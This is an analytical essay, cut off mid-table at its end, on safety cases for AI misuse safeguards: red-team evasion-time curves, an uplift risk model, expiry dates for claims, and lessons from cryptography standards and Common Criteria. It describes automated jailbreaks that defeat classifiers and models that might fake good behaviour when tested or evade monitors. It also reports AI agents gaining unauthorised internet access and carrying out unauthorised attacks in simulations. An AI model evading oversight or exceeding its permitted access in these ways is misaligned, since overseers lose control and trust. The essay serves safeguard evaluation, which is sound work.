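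The argument follows a five-step process from the UK AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation*, published in February 2025. The first step is to state what the safeguards must prevent, preferably naming the attackers and any assumptions about them.

### The novice and the red team

The attacker in this case is a novice with little or no relevant experience and less than $30,000. An attempt counts only if the novice spends more than two weeks on it.

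The red team has to be more competent on average than these novices, have at least the same resources, and want to succeed. The developer hires contractors known for getting past safeguards, pays them a wage plus a bonus for results, and drops those who do much worse than the others. It also runs a bug bounty that pays only for success. Contractors shouldn't own shares in the developer, because a successful attack could delay a release they would profit from. They can use anything a novice could, including other AI models, a cash budget and jailbreaks bought on black markets.

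Experts write a set of harmful requests covering each stage of the attack, and keep the set hidden from the people who build the safeguards. Red teamers can word a request however they like and start with the easiest, whereas a real attacker would need the answers in a particular order. A grader scores each answer from 0 (no help) to 1 (as helpful as the unguarded model's answer).

The result for each red teamer is a curve showing the number of requests fulfilled against the time spent evading safeguards. This curve is more informative than a count of universal jailbreaks because it includes attackers who get some of the answers slowly.

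Real account bans would keep interrupting the test, so the developer only tells red teamers when a ban would have happened and adds time to their score. A second red team measures how long it takes to get a new account past the identity checks, and experts adjust that time to account for illegal methods the team can't try. Suppose someone fulfils 50 requests in 20 days and triggers eight bans, each adding two days (invented figures). The curve would show 50 requests at 36 days.

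The developer also has to extend the curve beyond the requests that the red team fulfilled, and the estimate can depend heavily on the assumption used. In Anthropic's public contest of February 2025, the four people who got answers to all eight questions needed at least 33 hours each, and 50 on average, according to Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025). After the seventh answer, they needed at least three more hours for the last. If every further question also took three hours, 200 questions would take about 630 hours. If the finished jailbreak worked immediately on all the remaining questions, the 200 would take 50 hours.

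### From evasion time to expected harm

The uplift model converts these curves into a risk estimate. For each scenario, the expected harm per year is:

R = a × D × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt

Here a is the number of attempts per year and D is the expected damage from a successful one. The function f(t) describes how much time novices are willing to invest, and p(t) is the chance that an attempt succeeds if the novice invests time t. The integral averages that chance over all novices.

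Only p(t) changes between scenarios. Experts estimate p_none, the curve with no assistant, and use tests of the model's dangerous capabilities to estimate p_pre, the curve with an unguarded assistant. The curve with safeguards is p_post. The uplift is the harm that the guarded assistant adds:

U = R_post − R_none

(The paper prints p_pre in its formula for R_none, but its own definitions call for p_none.)

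The red team's results come in through p_post:

p_post(r/Q + E(r)) = p_pre(r/Q)

Here r is the number of requests, Q is the number the novice would make per day with an unguarded assistant, and E(r) is the number of days needed to evade the safeguards for all r requests. A novice with the guarded assistant reaches the same chance of success E(r) days later than one with the unguarded assistant.

Suppose an attack needs 200 requests. At 10 a day, it takes 20 days with an unguarded assistant. If the safeguards add 100 days, it takes 120 days. If someone then releases a universal jailbreak, and the safeguards add only two days for anyone using it, the attack takes 22 days. Suppose also that how long novices will persist is exponentially distributed with a mean of 30 days, so the share still trying after t days is e^(−t/30).

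The harm estimate assumes 10 attempts a year, $1 billion of damage per success, and a 5% chance of success for anyone who finishes the work. It also assumes that anyone who gives up has no chance and that finishing without an assistant takes 150 days. All these numbers are invented.

| Scenario | Days needed | Novices who persist | Expected damage per year | Uplift per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
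| No assistant | 150 | 0.7% | $3.4 million | None |
| Unguarded assistant | 20 | 51% | $257 million | $253 million |
| Safeguards hold | 120 | 2% | $9.2 million | $5.8 million |
| Universal jailbreak | 22 | 48% | $240 million | $237 million |

The safeguards work here by making the task take longer than people are willing to keep trying. The unguarded assistant saves a novice 130 days, and the safeguards reduce that saving by 100 days. If they eliminated the saving entirely, the novice would do just as well without the assistant, so the uplift would be zero.

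(Strictly, the distribution should start at 14 days, because a shorter effort doesn't count as an attempt. If it did, every share in the table would be about 1.6 times as large and the comparison would stay the same.)

This calculation needs the distribution of evasion times, not just the average. Suppose half the red team needs 10 days and the other half 190. The average is still 100, but 37% of novices who match the fast half would persist to the end, and almost none of the others would. Overall, 18% would finish, about ten times the share in the table. Clymer and colleagues avoid this error by treating E(r) as a distribution.

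### A claim that lasts one month at a time

The developer follows three policies. It tests the assistant before release and releases it only if the estimated risk is below the threshold. It keeps red teaming while the assistant is available, with testers who also search the internet for new jailbreaks, since novices can reuse what others share. If the forecast risk exceeds the threshold, it corrects the deployment within one month by improving the safeguards or, in an extreme case, restricting access. The AI Security Institute's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* describes the test results as a continuous signal of risk.

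At any time, the developer therefore claims only that risk will stay below the threshold for the next month, even if the safeguards suddenly stop working. Clymer and colleagues call the one-month figure arbitrary and use a simulation to check whether it is short enough. In the simulation, novices begin their attempts at random times, and at a chosen moment a universal jailbreak makes the safeguards useless. With the paper's example settings, risk crossed the threshold three months after the jailbreak. There was a delay because an attempt takes time even with a jailbreak.

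The three months begin when the jailbreak appears, but the developer's month begins when it identifies the problem. That leaves about two months for noticing it. The general condition is:

time to notice + time to correct < time for risk to reach the threshold

The invented example above would fail this test. A novice who started on the day the jailbreak appeared would finish in 22 days, before the month was over. A novice already 60 days into a 120-day attempt would have about half the answers and could finish in about 11 more days. Clymer and colleagues accept that a month is too slow if a jailbreak lets someone cause harm within days. A developer would have to work out the window separately for each kind of harm, and again for any new model that makes the work faster.

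The simulation may make the window look safer than it is, for two reasons. Clymer and colleagues assume that the jailbreak doesn't change how many people make an attempt, but a well-publicised one might attract more. Restricting access also doesn't remove answers that people have already saved, so some attempts could still succeed after the correction.

Anthropic's experience gives some idea of whether a month is realistic. In May 2025, it reported that it could build a new classifier in 30 to 40 minutes and evaluate it in an hour or two, though deploying it could take days. It expected to fix many jailbreaks within 1 to 10 days, but thought attacks that exposed fundamental weaknesses could take weeks or months. It also promised to investigate and take corrective action within 30 days if something happened that could materially weaken its argument.

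In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic said it knew of no universal jailbreak that had been publicly available since the new safeguards began. The jailbreaks it learned of privately had taken longer to fix than it had hoped. In June 2026, it switched Fable 5 off within hours of the government's order and brought it back with a new classifier 19 days later. A developer can therefore count on restricting access within a month, but is less certain to repair the safeguards in that time.

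### The same argument without the numbers

Anthropic's 2025 report makes much the same case for the company's models, but without an uplift model. Anthropic wrote that the risk "cannot be quantified in a way that is grounded in solid real-world statistics". It argued instead that its safeguards put significant obstacles in the most likely paths to harm. It did give one number, saying it expected highly effective, publicly known universal jailbreaks to be available on at most one day in every five to ten.

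Whether that is reassuring depends on how the novice uses the assistant. Suppose the novice can get answers only through a public jailbreak that works one day in ten. If the novice makes 10 requests on each day it works, 200 requests would take about 200 days, and only 0.1% of novices would persist that long. But if the novice could make all 200 requests on the first day it works, the average wait would be about 10 days. With 20 days of work after that, 37% would finish.

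Anthropic assumed the slower pattern, in which a novice needs dozens of queries over weeks or months. Clymer and colleagues similarly assume that novices ask a fixed number of questions per day and gain little from asking more.

### Numbers that experts have to guess

Almost every input except the evasion-cost curves depends on expert judgement. Attackers' willingness to persist has a particularly large effect. Doubling its mean in the example from 30 to 60 days raises the expected damage from an unguarded assistant by only 40%, but raises the uplift with safeguards from $5.8 million to $27 million. With strong safeguards, nearly all the remaining risk comes from a few unusually persistent people, and experts have very little evidence about how many such people exist.

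Clymer and colleagues call their model a toy with highly uncertain parameters, though they argue that an uncertain model is generally more helpful than none. They suggest choosing cautious values but warn that too much caution amounts to "crying wolf" and burdens companies for no reason. Cautious values compound quickly. In the example, if the developer also doubled its estimates of the number of attempts, the damage and the chance of success, the $27 million would become $213 million, and the assistant would fail a $100 million threshold that it passes on the original guesses.

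Experiments could replace some of the guesses. Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026) argue that developers should routinely measure how much a model increases people's ability to cause harm beyond what conventional tools allow. This increase is close to the difference between p_none and p_pre. Such experiments can't show how many people will attempt an attack or when they will give up.

To get those numbers, *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) uses a four-step procedure for questioning experts, meant to reduce overconfidence. The experts also estimate how AI changes the number of attackers, the number of attempts and the size of the harm, which Clymer and colleagues hold fixed. If the assistant in the example attracted enough people to double the number of attempts, the uplift with safeguards would rise from $5.8 million to about $15 million.

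Even a careful procedure needs enough experts. *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5*, which examines Anthropic's assessment of chemical and biological risk, notes that the expert evaluations may have involved fewer than ten people. Only three gave feedback on the model's help with chemical weapons.

In August 2026, Anthropic estimated the risk from novel biological weapons made by well-resourced groups, as Mowshowitz (2026) describes in *Anthropic Risk Report*. Anthropic put the chance that a given group tries at 1–10%, the chance that an attempt succeeds at 1–10%, and the chance that someone then uses the weapon at 5–20% per decade. Multiplying the high ends gives a risk 400 times as large as multiplying the low ends, and Mowshowitz thinks even the high end is too low.

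### Harms that need only a few answers

Clymer and colleagues accept that their safety case is hard to justify when a small number of requests can lead to significant harm. They leave open the problem of harms that happen too fast for the developer to respond.

This may matter even for slow, complicated attacks. Anthropic said in February 2026 that it was unsure whether a novice could get a detailed plan in one session and carry it out without further help, though it thought sustained advice was far more useful. Mowshowitz argues that one exchange could help substantially, because an attacker may be stuck on only one or two problems.

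The uplift model can represent this objection. In the example, evading the safeguards takes half a day per request. Suppose an unguarded open-weight model can answer 195 of the 200 questions without that delay, and the novice needs the guarded assistant for only the other five. The total delay falls from 100 days to two and a half, and 47% of novices would persist to the end. That is almost as bad as a universal jailbreak, although nobody has found one and the evasion-cost curve hasn't changed.

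The calculation violates one of Clymer and colleagues' assumptions, that novices make the same requests in the same order with or without safeguards. The five decisive questions might also be the hardest to get answered, which would lengthen the delay. A developer could partly address the problem by weighting each request by the time its answer saves, instead of counting all requests equally.

Clymer and colleagues do address a related difficulty, which is that there may be too many routes to harm to test them all. They suggest testing a task that is especially easy or especially close to legitimate work. If red teamers can't get help with that task, they probably can't get help with others in the same category.

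### Skilled attackers

The red-team evidence covers only novices. The safety case deals with skilled attackers through a separate claim, that the assistant can't add serious risk except by helping novices along one particular path. This claim rests on an expert assessment of capability tests, so it is an inability argument and can expire when the model improves.

Anthropic's assessment of weapons risk changed within months. In February 2026, it judged that Claude Opus 4.6 could not yet help well-resourced groups produce novel chemical or biological weapons. By August, it was reporting that its models might give relevant attackers significant help, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026). It had also changed its threshold for novel weapons from AI that could "significantly help" such attackers to AI that could "functionally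 substitute" for scarce human expertise, and its models did not meet the new threshold. If a safety case covered only novices, the August finding would be a reason to write a second case about experts.

Some people who misuse models for biology already have scientific training. Anthropic's *Threat intelligence report September 2026* (2026) describes biological misuse that Anthropic disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic sounds alarm on AI models being misused to develop biological weapons* describes the people in several cases as scientific researchers. Anthropic chose its most notable cases, so they don't show that most misusers are experts, and they involved less capable models than Fable or Mythos. But a red team that stands in for novices provides no evidence about attackers with scientific training unless it is also more skilled than they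 are.

### A model and safeguards that may differ from the ones tested

The developer also claims that the model behaves in the tests as it will with real users. Clymer and colleagues consider three ways this could be false: the model might misbehave very rarely, somebody might have poisoned its training data, or it might be faking good behaviour. They argue that a rare fault is unlikely to coincide with attempts to jailbreak the model for this one purpose, and that nobody able to poison a model is likely to want to help novices make pathogens. As for faking, they think a model is unlikely to have goals that such help would serve, and that models in 2025 couldn't fake good behaviour reliably enough to get through safety testing.

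The point about goals still seems strong, because the attacker here is a person and the model gains nothing from the attack. The point about ability is weaker now, because newer models recognise tests more often. Even a model with no goal of helping a weapon maker might refuse more firmly when it recognises a red-team exercise than it does with ordinary customers, which would make the measured evasion times too long. Classifiers are separate systems, so this would affect them less.

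Finally, the developer claims that the safeguards will stay in place. Clymer and colleagues support this by citing the developer's own policies and by judging that no outsider is likely to be both willing and able to remove the safeguards. At Anthropic, safeguards failed for an internal reason. The Next Web reports that from May 2025 to April 2026, the company's biological classifiers did not run on traffic from its human feedback platforms, where about 50,000 people produced about 133 million exchanges. A setting meant for internal use had switched off the blocking and the logging.

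A later review of the transcripts found no clearly concerning misuse, and Anthropic thought the gap was very unlikely to have raised real-world risk. But the company corrected its February risk rating from "very low" to "low" and concluded that similar gaps were more likely than it had believed.

Anyone with that access needed no time to evade the classifiers. If 2% of the novices in the example (an invented share) had an unguarded assistant, the uplift would rise from $5.8 million to $10.7 million. A red team attacking the public version would not have detected the gap, because the classifiers there were working.

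## How standards, laws and company frameworks name attackers and set dates

Clymer and colleagues had to make up their attacker, a novice with less than $30,000, and their one-month deadline. Two older fields, cryptography and security product certification, already have conventions to draw on. Cryptographers state how much work is needed to break a code, and a US government agency publishes dates after which people should stop using weaker codes. Laboratories that certify security products score attackers on a shared scale. AI laws and company policies now contain some of these elements, but they are more precise about dates than about attackers.

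### Key sizes with retirement dates

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) approves the cryptography that federal agencies may use and measures its strength in bits. A method has s bits of strength if breaking it takes about 2^s operations, so each extra bit doubles the attacker's work. A computer performing a billion billion operations a second would need about 165 million years to break a method with 112 bits of strength, and 65,536 times as long for one with 128 bits.

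The lifetime of a red team's margin is calculated the same way, but here the margin has a proper unit, bits. If attackers' computing power doubled every two years (an invented rate), the 16 extra bits would add 32 years of protection.

The figures are for an attacker with an ordinary computer. A large quantum computer running Shor's algorithm, known since 1994, would break both RSA and elliptic-curve cryptography, which let strangers agree on a secret key or check a signature. Nobody has built such a computer, but NIST is retiring both methods in favour of "post-quantum" ones designed to resist it. The present schedule comes from the final version of *Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography Standards* (Moody, Perlner and colleagues, 2026), which NIST published on 27 October.

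| Method | Strength against ordinary computers | Deprecated | Disallowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| RSA with 2048-bit keys | 112 bits | After 2030 | After 2035 |
| RSA with 3072-bit keys | 128 bits | After 2030 | After 2035 |
| Elliptic curve P-256 | 128 bits | After 2030 | After 2035 |

All three rows have the same dates because a longer key gives little protection against Shor's algorithm. The draft deprecated only the 112-bit strength after 2030, but the final version deprecates every approved key size after that year (Ivezic, 2026, *NIST IR 8547 Final*).

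Moody, Perlner and colleagues (2024) define "deprecated" and "disallowed" precisely in the draft. Organisations may keep using a deprecated method, but the data owner has to weigh the risk. They may not use a disallowed method for the stated purpose. A third status, legacy use, lets them use a method only to process data that is already protected, for example to decrypt an old file.

Some federal systems have earlier deadlines. An executive order of June 2026 requires agencies to move their most valuable and sensitive systems to post-quantum methods for agreeing on keys by 31 December 2030 and for signatures by 31 December 2031, according to *NIST Publishes Guidance to Meet Federal Post-Quantum Deadlines* (Coker, 2026).

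The dates also depend on the work of replacing systems. NIST had planned to disallow 112-bit public-key methods from the start of 2031. The draft softened this to deprecation. Attackers hadn't become any weaker, but organisations would be moving to post-quantum methods in those years anyway, and a strict date would have pushed them into replacing their systems twice.

### Data that an attacker records today

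An attacker can copy encrypted traffic now, store it, and decrypt it when a quantum computer becomes available. Security specialists call this "harvest now, decrypt later". The draft explains the consequence with a rule called Mosca's theorem. If data must stay secret for X years, the switch to new methods takes Y years, and a capable quantum computer is Z years away, an organisation is already too late when:

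X + Y > Z

Suppose a hospital must keep its records private for 20 years and needs 10 years to switch, and the computer arrives in year 15 (these figures are invented). A record sent today would lose its last 5 years of privacy. One sent in year 10, just before the switch is complete, would lose 15. The hospital can't undo this later, because the attacker already has the copies.

Nobody knows Z, the time until such computers appear, but Coker reports warnings from Microsoft and other companies that it could happen within five years. Y, the time needed to adopt the new methods, is easier to estimate. NIST expects adoption to take 10 to 20 years, according to EconoTimes' *NIST to Disallow Quantum-Vulnerable Cryptography After 2035* (2026).

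Unlike encryption, a login check has to be secure only at the moment it happens, so a recording of an old login is no use to an attacker once the system has switched to a new method. That probably helps explain why the federal deadline for agreeing on keys comes a year before the one for signatures.

AI safeguards divide in much the same way. A classifier on the developer's servers is like the login check, because it only has to stop current attackers and the developer can replace it later. Released weights are like the recorded traffic. If they contain knowledge that will stay dangerous for 20 years, the safeguard has to last for 20 years after the final download.

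### Scoring an attacker

Common Criteria is an international standard for testing the security of products such as smart cards. Its evaluators don't simply ask whether an attack works. They also score how much an attacker needs to carry it out, which they call the attack potential. Common Criteria's *Common Methodology for Information Technology Security Evaluation* (2022) gives points for five factors:

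- **Elapsed time**, from 0 points for a day or less to 19 for more than six months. This covers finding the flaw, developing the attack and carrying it out.
- **Expertise**, from 0 for a layman to 8 for a team that needs experts in several fields.
- **Knowledge of the product**, from 0 for public information to 11 for secrets that only a few people know.
- **Window of opportunity**, from 0 for unlimited access to 10 if the attacker needs access for at least a month or at least a hundred samples of the product.
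- **Equipment**, from 0 for standard tools to 9 for several kinds of custom-made equipment.

The total falls into one of five bands: Basic (0–9), Enhanced-Basic (10–13), Moderate (14–19), High (20–24) and Beyond High (25 or more). An invented example is an attack on a payment card, scored first for the specialist who discovers it and then for someone who uses a tool the specialist has published.

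| Factor | The specialist | Someone with the published tool |
|---|---|---|
| Elapsed time | Seven weeks: 7 | Three days: 1 |
| Expertise | Expert: 6 | Layman: 0 |
| Knowledge of the product | Confidential documents: 3 | Public: 0 |
| Window of opportunity | Three weeks, 50 cards: 4 | A few hours, two cards: 1 |
| Equipment | Specialised: 4 | Standard: 0 |
| **Total** | **24, High** | **2, Basic** |

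If the manufacturer claimed that the card resists attackers up to Moderate, the card passes on the specialist's score, because exploiting the flaw takes a stronger attacker than the claim covers. The evaluators class the flaw as a residual vulnerability. A claim to resist High attackers would fail. After the tool comes out, the unchanged card fails at every level.

The certificate is a working example of an indexed claim. It covers attackers up to a stated strength, a single successful attack within that strength refutes the claim, and anyone can look up how the evaluators arrived at the number.

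Common Criteria describes the values behind the number as "not mathematically proven" and calls for evaluators to adjust them for different technologies. One factor can also replace another, since an expert needs less time, and motivation has no points of its own. Several flaws that each look hard to exploit may be easy to exploit together.

Certificates also remain valid long after the evidence behind them is out of date. Under the EU's certification scheme, a certificate can last up to five years, or longer with official approval. Yet the Swedish Certification Body for IT Security, in *Scheme Note 22* (2022), tells evaluators to search public vulnerability databases again if 30 days or more have passed before they finalise their report. The body evidently thinks a month is long enough for new flaws to matter, at least before certification.

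### What the scale would make of a jailbreak

UK AISI's automated attack on Constitutional Classifiers shows roughly how the scale would work for AI. Suppose the "months of research" were four months, which scores 13 points. Expert skill adds 6 and specialised software adds 4. Public knowledge adds nothing, and neither does opportunity, because the institute's accounts were exempt from bans. The total is 23, which is rated High. If bans had forced the attacker to obtain hundreds of accounts, opportunity would have added 10 points, bringing the total to 33, well into Beyond High.

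Someone who copied the finished jailbreak would score about 0, so the same weakness could be at either end of the scale, depending on whether the attacker has to discover it. Smart card evaluators deal with this by giving one set of points for identifying an attack and another for exploiting it, as shown in slides from GlobalPlatform (2026), an industry body that sets standards for secure chips. The slides also describe attacks that scale from one device to many as "catastrophic", and jailbreaks scale easily.

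The slides list further problems that also arise in AI. For connected devices, remote attacks matter more than physical ones, and manufacturers patch the devices regularly, whereas a smart card often can't be updated. A method designed for a fixed object that the attacker holds therefore suits open weights better than a hosted model whose classifiers change every few weeks.

UK AISI's attack needed 660,000 queries but cost only $330. Common Criteria has no separate entry for money, so the $330 doesn't appear in the score. Such an attacker is also hard to place on a scale designed for people with laboratory equipment.

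### What the EU Code and California's law require

The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice comes closest to requiring an indexed claim. Developers of general-purpose models can sign the Code to show that they comply with the AI Act. Its safety and security chapter covers the most capable models. Before releasing one, a signatory must write a model report justifying why the remaining risk is acceptable.

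The justification must describe the safety margins the developer allowed and list the reasonably foreseeable conditions under which it would no longer hold. The second requirement is effectively an expiry condition, and it is unusual for a regulator to make a developer state in advance what would prove its justification wrong.

The Code is weaker on naming attackers. It requires signatories to set a security goal that names the threat actors their security measures should stop, including insiders and non-state outsiders. But this goal covers only people who might steal the model's weights or otherwise break into the company. For people who misuse the model through ordinary access, the Code requires only that safeguards be robust enough under adversarial pressure, such as jailbreaking or fine-tuning. A developer could satisfy that wording with a red team of almost any strength.

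OpenAI's May 2026 *Frontier Governance Framework* explains how the company complies with the Code and with California's law, and it contains the rules on updates. If OpenAI has reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined the justification, it reassesses the risk and updates the report as appropriate. The framework's examples are further training that changes the model's capabilities, new uses or integrations that raise the risk, and a serious incident. For its most capable models, OpenAI also decides every six months whether an update is needed.

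OpenAI will not consider the six-monthly update necessary if the model's capabilities haven't materially changed, if OpenAI plans to release a more capable model in less than a month, or if the model counts as similarly safe or safer under the Code.

The first exception is a mistake if the argument rests on safeguards, because an unchanged model becomes easier to attack as attackers improve. If their strength doubled at METR's rate, it would roughly triple in six months. The general duty to update might still apply, since better attackers can undermine a justification too, but somebody would first have to notice that attackers had improved, which a calendar date doesn't require.

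California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier AI Act, has been in force since January 2026 and requires less detail. A large developer must publish a framework explaining how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risks, including how it protects unreleased weights from insiders and outsiders. The developer must review the framework at least once a year and publish any material change, with reasons, within 30 days. It must also publish a transparency report when it releases a new or substantially modified frontier model.

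The law requires the developer to explain what would trigger an update to its framework. It doesn't require safety margins, a description of the attackers that safeguards should withstand, or a list of conditions under which the developer's conclusions would fail. So the annual date applies to the company's general procedure, and a claim about a particular model can go unexamined until the developer modifies the model or decides to review the claim.

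This is a reasonable choice for a transparency law, which aims to show outsiders what companies do. But it means a Californian reader can learn how a developer makes its decisions and may still not learn which attackers it considered.

### Whom the companies have in mind

OpenAI's framework sets out three tiers each for cyberattacks, loss of control, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. It sets no tiers for harmful manipulation, the fourth risk it covers, and calls OpenAI's approach to it exploratory. Several of the tiers specify who the model would help. In biology and chemistry, a model reaches the second tier if it gives "meaningful counterfactual assistance" to novices who want to create a known threat. It reaches the third if it could enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or could complete the whole process without human help. In cybersecurity,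 the second tier covers substantial help to small organisations.

These are the people the model might help. The framework doesn't describe the people who would defeat the model's safeguards, who may be different. A novice may use a jailbreak that an expert published, so safeguards designed to withstand only a novice's own skill would be too weak.

OpenAI's framework also defines novices only partly. It describes them as people with "a basic relevant technical background", which is more than Clymer and colleagues assume, but doesn't specify their budget or deadline, so a red team couldn't tell from the definition how many weeks to spend.

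OpenAI's definition measures the help a novice gets against a baseline of unlimited access to the tools available in 2021. This is a good choice because the baseline stays fixed when competitors release new models, unlike the one in Anthropic's severity scale for jailbreaks. But now that capable open models exist, the 2021 baseline is becoming less useful for measuring how much harm one more model adds.

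For loss of control, the attacker is the model itself. A second-tier model can reliably evade detection across various evaluation methods, including monitors that read its reasoning. At the third tier, monitoring can't reliably detect that the model is evading human control, or rule it out. OpenAI calls most of these tiers exploratory. Their one advantage over the others is that they state the attacker's strength in terms of the safeguard it can defeat.

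OpenAI also says it allows for safety margins. For example, it has treated models as crossing a capability threshold when it couldn't rule this out, even without direct evidence. This is a sensible margin for error in measuring what the model can do, but it doesn't make the red team any stronger than the attackers it represents. OpenAI also treats the result of a single attempt to draw out a model's abilities as a lower bound on what people will later get from it. The same reasoning should apply to tests of safeguards, with one red team's success rate treated as a lower bound on what later attackers will achieve.

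Anthropic's and Google DeepMind's policies group attackers differently. The table uses the May 2025 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic's 2026 risk reports, and the September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| People the model might help | Novices with a basic technical background, experts, small organisations | People with a basic technical background; in 2026, also well-resourced groups seeking novel weapons | For weapons, people or groups with low to medium resources |
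| People who might steal the weights | Insiders, with no outside group named | Criminal hackers, terrorist groups, corporate spies, ordinary insiders | For the weapons threshold, professional but opportunistic hackers |
| Attackers left out | None stated | States that target Anthropic specifically; sophisticated insiders | By implication, major criminal groups and states |
| What prompts a new assessment | Grounds to think the justification has failed; a decision every six months | In the 2025 policy, a fourfold rise in effective computing power or six months of accumulated improvements | A new frontier model, or a later version with meaningful new capabilities |

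Anthropic's statement of which attackers it excluded is the most useful entry in the table, because it shows readers worried about a hostile state that the 2025 security standard didn't cover one. OpenAI's published framework is a summary, and the full version may name more attackers, but someone who reads only the summary can't tell whether OpenAI claims to resist a state or just didn't mention it.

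Nearly all the triggers concern changes in the developer's own model: more computing power, new capabilities or a new version. None of the three lists a specific improvement in attackers as a reason to test again, such as a stronger open model or a new kind of automated attack. OpenAI's general wording could cover such an improvement, and so could Anthropic's separate promise in 2025 to act within 30 days if something materially weakened its argument. In November 2026 OpenAI added safety cases and staged reviews, which a model must pass as it moves from research to staff use and then to release. Those reviews are also tied to the model's progress rather than to that of attackers.

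### Where the comparison with cryptography fails

An AI developer can't simply publish a strength in bits and a retirement date, because those bits come from a mathematical problem and AI safeguards don't rest on one. Breaking RSA, as far as anyone knows, requires factoring a very large number. Mathematicians have studied factoring in public for decades, and they can calculate how much longer the fastest known method takes when the key is longer. Nobody has proved that there is no faster method, so the claim could still fail, but nearly everyone who has worked on the problem has failed to find one, and they had every reason to publish a success.

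AI safeguards don't rest on a mathematical problem, such as factoring, that an attacker must solve. There is also no agreed best attack from which to calculate how much work an attacker would need to do, so testers have only the best attack they tried. That is how Circuit Breakers could look strong against automated attacks in one study and fail completely in another. AI safeguards also have no equivalent of a longer key. A developer can train a classifier on twice as much data, but no formula predicts whether attacks will then take twice as much work, a thousand times as much or the same amount.

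Cryptographers also don't need a grader to judge whether an attack worked, because they can check whether a recovered key decrypts the message. FAR.AI's grader, by contrast, missed almost a quarter of the successful jailbreaks in a labelled sample.

Cryptographers have had unusually long notice of their next attacker, a quantum computer running Shor's algorithm. The algorithm has been public for over thirty years, but it is uncertain when somebody will build the machine to run it. By contrast, UK AISI's attack on Constitutional Classifiers became public about a year after the contest they had mostly survived, and no schedule drawn up then could have included it.

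NIST sorts post-quantum methods into broad categories instead of rating them in bits because, as Moody and colleagues explain in the draft, nobody can accurately predict the cost, speed and memory of future quantum computers. Each category has a well-understood reference method, and a new method belongs there if it should be at least as hard to break as the reference. AI testers could adopt this approach more easily than a rating in bits, by running the same attacks against a new safeguard and an old one whose weaknesses they know. FAR.AI's leaderboard already compares models in this way, though its ranking holds only for the attacks it includes.

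Replacing a cryptographic method across the world's computers takes 10 to 20 years, so NIST has to announce a retirement date long before anybody can break the old method. AI developers have an advantage here, because replacing a classifier can take only days. The developer of a hosted model can therefore wait for evidence of a stronger attacker before replacing a safeguard, provided it looks for that evidence often. For released weights, the replacement time is infinite, so no value of Z in Mosca's formula is large enough.

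## What the cases share, and how to write a claim that can expire

A developer's ability to replace a safeguard affects what happens after a claim fails, but not how soon it fails. The table compares seven claims on both points. Six come from earlier sections. The seventh is Google DeepMind's 2025 argument that Gemini 2.5 Pro couldn't scheme well enough to cause severe harm, which outside safety specialists assessed in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026).

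| Claim | Attacker and access | Unit of budget | Grader | What weakened it | Time taken | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MetaSecAlign resists planted instructions (July 2025) | A fixed list of attacks, hidden in what the agent reads | Number of attacks | The benchmark's automated check | A search that adapts to the defence | About three months | Retraining, but not for downloaded copies |
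| Constitutional Classifiers resist universal jailbreaks (February 2025) | 339 people using a chat window | Hours | Automated grader | An automated attack costing $330 | About a year | Partial |
| Fable 5 has no known universal jailbreak (June 2026) | Bounty participants; access not stated | Hours | Not stated | A narrower bypass, which Anthropic called minor | Three days | New classifier 19 days after the shutdown |
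| RMU removes dangerous knowledge (2024) | Someone who asks the unlearned model questions | Questions | Multiple-choice score | Fine-tuning on about ten unrelated examples | Under a year | None for downloaded copies |
| Watermarks survive many small edits (2025) | Editing software with an affordable AI judge | Edits | AI judge, then ten volunteers | A trained model that rewrites the text in one pass | None, since the attack already existed | New text only |
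| Gemini 2.5 Pro can't scheme well enough to cause severe harm (2025) | The model itself, on test tasks | Tasks | Task scores | An outside review that found the evidence weak | By April 2026 | Better tests or a narrower claim |
| OpenAI's training runs can't reach the internet (2026) | The model in training, with its tools | None reported | Automated monitoring | An agent that gained limited access | Weeks after the August rules | Training resumed after 11 days |

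The times in the table reflect when somebody tried a better attack or examined the evidence more closely, and the table includes only claims that were later weakened. We therefore can't use the average time to estimate how long the next claim will last.

Several of the successful attacks used a resource that the original test hadn't counted. The classifier contest counted hours, but the automated attack used queries. Attackers used training examples against unlearning methods whose tests had counted questions. A claim should therefore state a limit on every resource that an attacker could substitute for another.

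### What a repair fixes

Anthropic developed a countermeasure after the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) ran an automated attack on its classifiers. AISI warned that better classifiers alone might not stop the attack. In May 2026, *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* reported that the attack still got past the latest deployed classifier 92% to 100% of the time, in a test of 25 harmful biology requests on three Claude models. The test covered only the classifier, so it doesn't show whether account bans or monitoring across many requests would have stopped the attacker. But it does show why a developer has to retest a hosted model after a patch before relying on the safety claim.

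Watermarks fall between hosted models, which a developer can patch, and released weights, which it can't. The developer can improve the mark on new text but can't add it to pages that people have already copied.

Removing a watermark without a good judge can ruin the text, and some jailbreaks also make a model's answers worse. Anthropic's *Next generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that certain techniques cut a model's score on a PhD-level science test from 74% to as low as 32%. This loss of capability gives some protection against people who need expert help, but the automated attack reduced the models' capabilities by less than 5%. A developer that relies on jailbreaks making answers worse has to watch for attacks that do less damage, even if they succeed no more often.

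In monitoring, each new model is a new attacker. In September 2026, UK AISI reported that GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorised attacks on software supply chains in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models had. Developers also try to give models some of the abilities that would void an inability argument. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* notes that a model that understands its own situation is a more useful product. The review therefore recommends that a safety case justify how long it is valid and describe the behaviour that would invalidate it.

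### A specimen claim

Suppose an invented company hosts an invented model called Heron 3. A vague version of its safety claim might be:

> Extensive expert testing found no universal jailbreak for biological weapons in Heron 3.

The full version begins:

> The attacker described below has at most a 5% chance of finding a universal jailbreak for biological weapons in Heron 3.1 with safeguard version 14. This claim expires on 1 March 2027.

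| Part | What the company states | What a reviewer can check |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker | One person with a biology degree and no professional experience of attacking AI, using any public jailbreak or open-weight model available on 30 November 2026 | Whether likely misusers are really this unskilled |
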